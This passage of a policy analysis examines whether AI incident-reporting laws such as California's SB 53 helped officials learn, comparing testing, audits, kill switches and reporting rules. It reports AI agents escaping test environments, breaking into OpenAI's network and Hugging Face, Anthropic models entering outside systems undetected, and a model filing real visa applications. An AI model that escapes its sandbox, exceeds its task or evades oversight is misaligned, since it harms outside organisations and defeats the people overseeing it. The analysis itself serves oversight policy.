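Officials need some expertise to recognize that a company's account is incomplete, so the requests are a modest sign that the office has it. The office may learn more from the replies than it did from the original incident report. But Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents at all. If it does not, the office may have skilled staff who lack the authority to pursue the cases that worry them most.

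The European example also gives only limited support to the argument for modest rules. The AI Act lets the EU impose large fines and take models off the market, and the EU needed specialists to use those powers. SB 53 gives Cal OES much less to do, and the governor asked for a small staff to match.

### What testing teaches

The Next Web reports that in the months before August, the European AI Office and its outside evaluators struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. Britain's AISI, which tests models mainly by agreement with their developers, had no such trouble. It published an evaluation of Mythos's hacking abilities on April 13, six days after Anthropic announced the project that gave selected organizations access to the model. California's legislative staff cited this British evaluation of a Californian company's model in their background paper.

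Unlike incident reports, testing lets the government choose the conditions of measurement and gives officials practical experience. AISI put models from two companies through the same hacking challenge, while a company's report would have covered only its own models, in tests it designed itself. AISI's staff also had to catch and stop misbehaving agents themselves, and officials who have done that are likely to ask better questions when a company describes a similar incident.

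But the AISI case shows that testing can do harm. When no law requires testing, it depends on the companies' cooperation. A developer could offer an older model, limit the time available or stop taking part.

Some dangers would not show up in a test of a finished model. Outside testers could have found that OpenAI's model was good at hacking, but not that the company had missed warnings about its agents. To learn that, a government needs reports, insiders or the power to demand records.

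Testing therefore seems better for building skill, while reporting seems better for learning what happens inside a company. Reports are much more useful when the people reading them have that skill. Among the bodies that receive reports on frontier AI, only the European AI Office clearly has both technical staff and the power to request more information, as the federal car-safety agency does.

### What the US government keeps to itself

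The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has testing agreements with leading companies, so it could know more about unreleased American models than any state agency does. But the public and most legislators can learn little about the federal testing framework that President Trump ordered in June. In early November 2026, the administration was refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

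There are good reasons to keep some test results secret, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers could help criminals. Those reasons are much weaker for basic facts, such as which kinds of danger the government tests for and whether a company has ever changed a model because of the results. AISI published an account of its own embarrassing incident within about a week of discovering it.

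Federal experts may understand the models very well, but members of Congress who are deciding whether to make testing compulsory cannot learn from the voluntary tests unless the administration briefs them privately. The information in the states' confidential reports may also fail to reach lawmakers, although state legislators will at least get yearly summaries.

### Do rules create their own experts?

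A more ambitious version of the learning argument is that passing a rule creates a group of skilled officials who then press for better rules. If this is right, the rule should create technical posts that would not otherwise exist, and capable people should fill them and stay. Those people should also find flaws in the rule and propose changes that lawmakers take seriously.

Europe has clearly met the first of these conditions and partly met the second. New York's policy job includes recommending changes, so its office may eventually meet the third. In California, Snow told the hearing that Cal OES was reviewing SB 53's thresholds and would work with legislators if the thresholds needed to change. This is a small sign of the predicted process, though the break-ins had already made the problem obvious by then.

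California gave Cal OES, the office that receives SB 53's reports, only a supporting role when it sought ideas for a stronger law. In September 2026, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave the Government Operations Agency two months to recommend changes, in consultation with Cal OES and national experts. According to the Governor of California, the four outside advisers included Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who had advised the US AI Safety Institute. That institute was the predecessor of the federal testing center, so at least one adviser had gained relevant experience at a testing body.

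Cal OES may have contributed more than the published credits suggest, and eleven months is a short time to develop experts. New York will provide a better test after January 2027, because its office can consider new reporting requirements without waiting for the legislature. If its staff use the first reports to find and close gaps in the rules, that would be good evidence that officials can learn enough from administering a modest law to improve it.

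## Did later policy use the information, and would other rules have taught more?

Policy changed after the break-ins, so the fourth step of the learning argument has partly come true. But there is no public sign that a statutory report contributed to any of the changes. Officials explained why they wanted new rules by citing incidents that companies, victims, government testers and journalists had already made public. Some of the changes were also under way before anyone had heard of the break-ins.

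### Laws that came before the break-ins

New York's lawmakers adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident in March 2026, less than three months after SB 53 took effect. Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois version on July 6, ten days before Hugging Face announced the attack on its systems. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that SB 53 inspired both frameworks. Lawmakers in both states copied its text before anyone had seen its results. Copying gave companies one definition to follow in three states but left all three states with the same gap to close.

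Newsom signed two auditing laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, in early September. SB 813 sets up a system for certifying independent verification organizations, outside bodies with the expertise to assess AI models for safety. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. These laws look more like a response to the break-ins, but the Senate passed SB 813 by 31 votes to 7 before the summer's disclosures, according to *SB 813* (2026), a July 1 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

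The committee based its case on other material. It quoted a June essay in which Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for governments to "go beyond transparency to more serious and binding regulation". It described the audits in the Illinois bill and in the draft Great American AI Act, under which licensed verification organizations would check large developers twice a year. It also listed several California bills, including SB 53, that had lost their audit requirements in the legislature.

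Legislators got some of the most useful evidence from a lobbying letter by opponents of auditing, rather than from transparency or reporting rules. In it, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups complained that the AI auditing ecosystem was "virtually non-existent", with no comprehensive standards for audits and no robust rules for auditors' conduct. The committee concluded that the main obstacle to mandatory audits was the lack of a system for deciding who may audit and by what standards, and the two bills were meant to create one.

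The July version of SB 813 did not require any company to hire an auditor, and failing to meet the new standards would not by itself have made a company liable. California has until May 2027 to publish its criteria for verification organizations, so it will not have certified any when its legislators next debate AI safety.

### OpenAI's request

On August 21, OpenAI became the first major AI company to ask California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company defining these incidents as conduct that could bypass another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

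This request clearly grew out of the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI itself had disclosed a month earlier. It also went beyond the definition of an incident. A company can avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them, a weakness LawAI had also identified, and a duty to monitor would make that harder.

OpenAI's definition covers only harm to third parties, which is convenient for the company because it would leave out the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own network. An official worried about losing control of AI might care more about that intrusion than about the theft of four code repositories.

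Nathan Calvin of Encode welcomed the proposal anyway. He wrote that the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to policymakers, and that it helps to have OpenAI say so. A Business Insider journalist was more cynical, pointing out that OpenAI could now advertise how good its unreleased models were at hacking and take credit for slowing them down. Both may be right. The proposal came in the last days of the legislative session, and SB 53's definition of an incident has not changed.

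### Newsom's order and the November report

Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 on September 18. It directed the Government Operations Agency to study four changes to state law:

- verification organizations working inside large developers' labs
- independent checks of safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments
- a "kill switch" for frontier models, which an outside body would test regularly
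- a wider definition of a critical safety incident

The last item bears most directly on the learning argument. The new definition would include "a range of loss-of-control incidents" and cover those that large developers had recently reported. In the order's preamble, the State of California cites as its reasons "revelations" about people apparently trying to make bioweapons with AI, and about agents that hacked other companies, "in some instances undetected for months". That phrase fits Anthropic's January incident, which the company had made public nine days earlier. The preamble mentions no report to Cal OES.

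Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, also describes the order as a response to public alarm about the break-ins and the Anthropic researcher's resignation that month. She notes that the kill switch and other parts of the order came from the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024.

Cal OES may have told the governor more in private. SB 53 lets it send him incident reports, and his order required the Government Operations Agency to consult Cal OES. But the order's text shows no sign that confidential reports influenced it.

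The agency's answer, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared on November 18. According to the Governor of California's summary of its main recommendations, the state, rather than the companies, would set baseline safety standards for all AI developers. Independent bodies would test models throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would report more kinds of incident and develop verified ways of shutting their models down, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. California could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human help.

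The governor's summary justifies all this by citing "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped their test environments and exploited outside platforms. Officials could have reached that number without confidential reports. By then, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had publicly acknowledged more than 20 cases of misbehavior, though not all were escapes, and Britain's AISI had counted 19 unauthorized actions in its own tests.

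The most drastic proposal, the cap on recursive self-improvement, comes from the state's worry about where the companies' research is heading. None of the known break-ins involved a model designing its successor, so the state is proposing a limit before any such incident. In 2024 Newsom rejected SB 1047 partly because it lacked an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. Two years later, his administration had seen enough of AI's development to act on a forecast.

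Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Cal OES's first yearly report is due on January 1, so legislators could have a summary of statutory reports while they rewrite the law.

### What moved officials in Washington

The federal government has no reporting law for frontier AI, so its response to incidents shows what officials can do with voluntary disclosures alone. In October, Anthropic revealed that a model it was testing had applied for American visas. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted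 that instead. It filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic told the government about them itself.

The White House's new AI task force then said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Within days it asked a senior defense official, Emil Michael, to design a process for reporting breaches and hacks to the government. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training. A voluntary disclosure apparently prompted the government to start building a reporting system within about a week.

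That system still had no legal backing. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies were still deciding how, when and what to report after a breakout.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, from December 2026, compares three proposals in Congress: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act. All three would set up a federal regulator that could block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would station government evaluators inside the companies. Their sponsors could not have used published findings from SB 53's incident reports, because California has not published any. The state laws may still have helped them as examples to copy or improve on. CSIS sees an emerging consensus around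 safety frameworks of the kind that California, New York and Illinois require.

### Can legislators learn from a law's failure?

California's law did contribute something in August, when a state official told legislators that the country's best-known AI break-in fell below the law's reporting threshold. Because of that answer, general alarm about AI became a specific complaint about one definition. Five weeks later, Newsom ordered officials to work on that definition. A legislature without a reporting law would have had to start where the White House did, by asking who should receive reports and how.

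This is learning, but defenders of modest laws had said that the rule itself would produce the information. Here the information came from elsewhere and showed that the rule did not work. Legislators can learn from a reporting law's failure only if people hear about the unreported incident some other way. If Hugging Face had not noticed its intruder and OpenAI had kept quiet, SB 53 would have required just as little, and legislators would have had no reason to think anything was wrong.

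Legislators could also have found the gap by reading the bill. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the reporting thresholds when the law passed, according to Mission Local. Better drafts had existed. The versions of the California and New York bills that the Carnegie Endowment compared in July 2025 would both have required a report if an outsider gained access to a model's weights, even if nobody was hurt. On the day Newsom signed SB 53, Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lawmakers had weakened it after lobbying by the technology industry.

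So lawmakers knew the definition was narrow, but they may not have known which events it would miss. The incidents that embarrassed the state involved models that attacked other organizations during the developers' own tests, whereas someone reading the bill in 2025 might have worried most about thieves copying a model's weights without hurting anyone. OpenAI's proposal and Newsom's order are both aimed at attacks by models during testing, which suggests that OpenAI and Newsom learned something specific from the summer's incidents.

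The break-ins probably changed political will more than knowledge, though. In 2024 eight members of Congress from California had urged Newsom to veto SB 1047, calling the dangers behind it "hypothetical". That was much harder to say after July 2026. If lawmakers narrowed a definition to satisfy opponents and widened it again once the danger became embarrassing, they already knew it was narrow and didn't need to learn that from the law in between.

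Another weakness of learning from failure is that people repair the failures they have seen. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche 2026) points out that the state laws require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the companies must keep. Such evidence can be lost, as when OpenAI accidentally erased its agents' first message board in July. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* finds a similar problem in Europe, where the rules do not require an independent outside investigation. Newsom's four topics did not include investigating incidents or preserving evidence, so a new definition could bring the state more reports without much more information about causes.

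Another gap is that state reporting duties apply only to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and a wider definition of an incident would not change that. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes a University of Toronto experiment in which freely available AI models, running on local computers, powered a worm that changed its strategy as it spread between devices. Matias and Zhang consider this more worrying than the Hugging Face breach. This gap may not get the same attention until such a worm spreads outside an experiment.

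### Would SB 1047 have revealed more?

Scott Wiener told Mission Local that he believes the stricter bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face breach, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". He is probably right. SB 1047 would have made developers tell the attorney general within 72 hours about several kinds of safety incident, including a model acting on its own rather than at a user's request. It did not require injury or deception, the two conditions that make SB 53 so hard to trigger. But the incident had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, meaning mass casualties or damage on a comparable scale. OpenAI could have disputed whether the breach did that, just as it could dispute whether the breach "materially increased catastrophic risk" under SB 53.

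The table compares how four texts would apply to three of the 2026 cases. Newsom's order only requires a study of a new definition, so the answers in its row are the least certain.

| | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | OpenAI's agents break into its own network | Anthropic's models enter outside systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 today | No, according to Cal OES, though a court could disagree | Probably not | No, according to Mission Local |
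| OpenAI's August proposal | Yes | No, because there was no third party | Probably |
| Newsom's order | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| SB 1047 | Probably, if it raised the risk of critical harm | Possibly, on the same condition | Possibly, on the same condition |

Wider coverage would not necessarily have brought the news sooner. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on July 20 and told the public on July 21, two days before a 72-hour deadline would have expired. SB 1047 could have made a bigger difference in June. OpenAI's staff investigated an alert on June 27 and found agents moving through the company's network. If they had treated that as a reportable incident, the attorney general would have heard by June 30, eleven days before the attack on Hugging Face began. But they did not think it serious enough to stop the test, so they might well have decided not to report it either.

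#### What the audits might have found

SB 1047 would also have required every covered developer to hire an outside auditor each year, starting January 1, 2026. The auditor would have checked whether the company was complying with the bill, and the attorney general could have asked for the unredacted report, according to LegiPlex. Nathan Calvin told Mission Local that the state could have started working on mandatory audits and on measures to prevent this kind of loss of control.

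A yearly audit could easily have missed what the agents at OpenAI were doing. About 60 days passed between their first message to one another on May 12 and the attack on July 11, so an audit on a random day of the year would have had about a one-in-six chance of falling in that period. An earlier audit might still have found that OpenAI's test environment was easy to escape, if the auditor had tested it.

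The case for audits is stronger at Anthropic. Its models had been entering other organizations' systems since January, and the company did not know until late July. Its staff found the January incident only when gathering records for METR. This is good evidence that outside scrutiny can lead a company to find incidents it has missed. An audit in the spring might have prompted the same search several months earlier.

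However, few people were available to do this work. The trade groups had an interest in saying that AI auditing barely existed, but the legislature agreed with them enough to pass two laws about it. A mandate in January 2026 might have produced hurried audits by firms with little experience. It might also have created the profession sooner, because companies would have had to pay for audits.

A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would "very roughly" have sped up state AI policy by about two years. That estimate fits the dates for mandatory audits, which would have begun in California in January 2026. The first in any state are now due in Illinois from January 2028. For the rest of the bill, the estimate is a guess, and it assumes that lawsuits or amendments would not have delayed SB 1047. The bill also had flaws, including a cost threshold that DeepSeek's cheap model soon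 made look arbitrary.

Newsom's office answered such criticism by pointing to the law he did sign, SB 53, which a spokesperson wrote "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs." The law does provide for yearly recommendations, but they concern which models and developers it covers, not which incidents companies must report. Newsom needed a separate executive order to reopen the definition that had failed. The state can revise SB 53, as it can any law, but the recommendations came four months after OpenAI's disclosure, and the law has not yet been revised.

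Two members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local they did not regret opposing it. Khanna argues that regulation should come from the federal government, through an AI safety institute with authority over reinforcement learning, the kind of training he blames for the breach. That would address the cause more directly than a state audit, but no such institute has that authority, and California's choice in 2024 was between SB 1047 and no such law for at least a year.

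### What would have come out with no law at all?

The public would probably have learned almost everything it knows about the break-ins without SB 53. No known case became public because of a reporting law. GovAI says the public learned about the recent incidents from independent research and from disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators, and it takes this as a sign of important gaps in the reporting rules.

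It is less clear whether the law was needed to get the safety documents published. OpenAI and Anthropic were already writing frameworks and system cards, but OpenAI might not have written its Frontier Governance Framework without pressure from regulators. Without the law, the Midas Project's complaints would have threatened only OpenAI's reputation. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) makes a similar point in the law's favor, calling mandatory transparency "the right starting point", partly because it holds developers to their safety commitments.

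Without a law, a company that had made no such commitments would have been freer to stay silent. No known case shows this happening, but most of the evidence comes from companies that chose to talk. SB 53 may matter most for a developer that has not yet had a public incident and would rather not publish anything.

### Did modest laws delay stronger ones?

The clearest evidence that a modest law displaced a stronger one comes from New York, where Governor Hochul got the legislature to replace its broader reporting triggers with California's. Without California's SB 53 as a respectable alternative, she would have had to defend a weaker definition on its merits. She might still have done so, or vetoed the bill, since the industry would have lobbied her either way. New York will begin collecting reports in January under a definition that California is already trying to replace.

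An earlier draft of SB 53 was stronger. The bill's author narrowed it to meet opponents' objections, and the cuts included a requirement for yearly audits (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). Those audits would not have started until 2030, so dropping them did not reduce what the state learned in 2026. But it removed a deadline that might have pushed the state to start certifying auditors earlier.

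Newsom's office also used the law as a defense. When Mission Local asked about the vetoed bill in September, the spokesperson complained that the question ignored SB 53. Critics expect politicians to use a weak law this way, as proof that they have dealt with the problem. But Newsom ordered work on stronger rules that same month.

Illinois is the best evidence on the other side. Its legislators adopted California's framework and added independent audits, and both OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. OpenAI had fought SB 1047 and backed SB 53 only after Newsom signed it. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* reports that by the summer of 2026 the company was also supporting California bills on independent safety assessments and auditor standards. Amodei called for going beyond transparency five months after SB 53 took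 effect and a month before the first break-in became public, so the break-ins cannot explain his position.

The modest law may have contributed to this change of position. Companies that already publish safety frameworks have less to lose when a state has someone check them, and they may prefer one demanding rule to many different ones. But their models had also become much more dangerous in those months. Amodei gave that as his reason, writing that risks which had once been abstract were now "clearly here". A company alarmed by its own models might have asked for regulation even if it had not already been filing reports with California.

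The longest delay began before there was any law. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and asked for better evidence. *SB 53*, a July 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reprints part of his veto message, including the promise that "California will not abandon its responsibility." The state spent a year writing SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, and most of another waiting to see what it would produce. In November 2026 his administration recommended independent audits and a way to shut models down, but the incidents that persuaded it had mostly come to light outside SB 53. Had Newsom signed nothing in 2025, the same break-ins would probably have led him to much the same proposals, with less existing law to amend.
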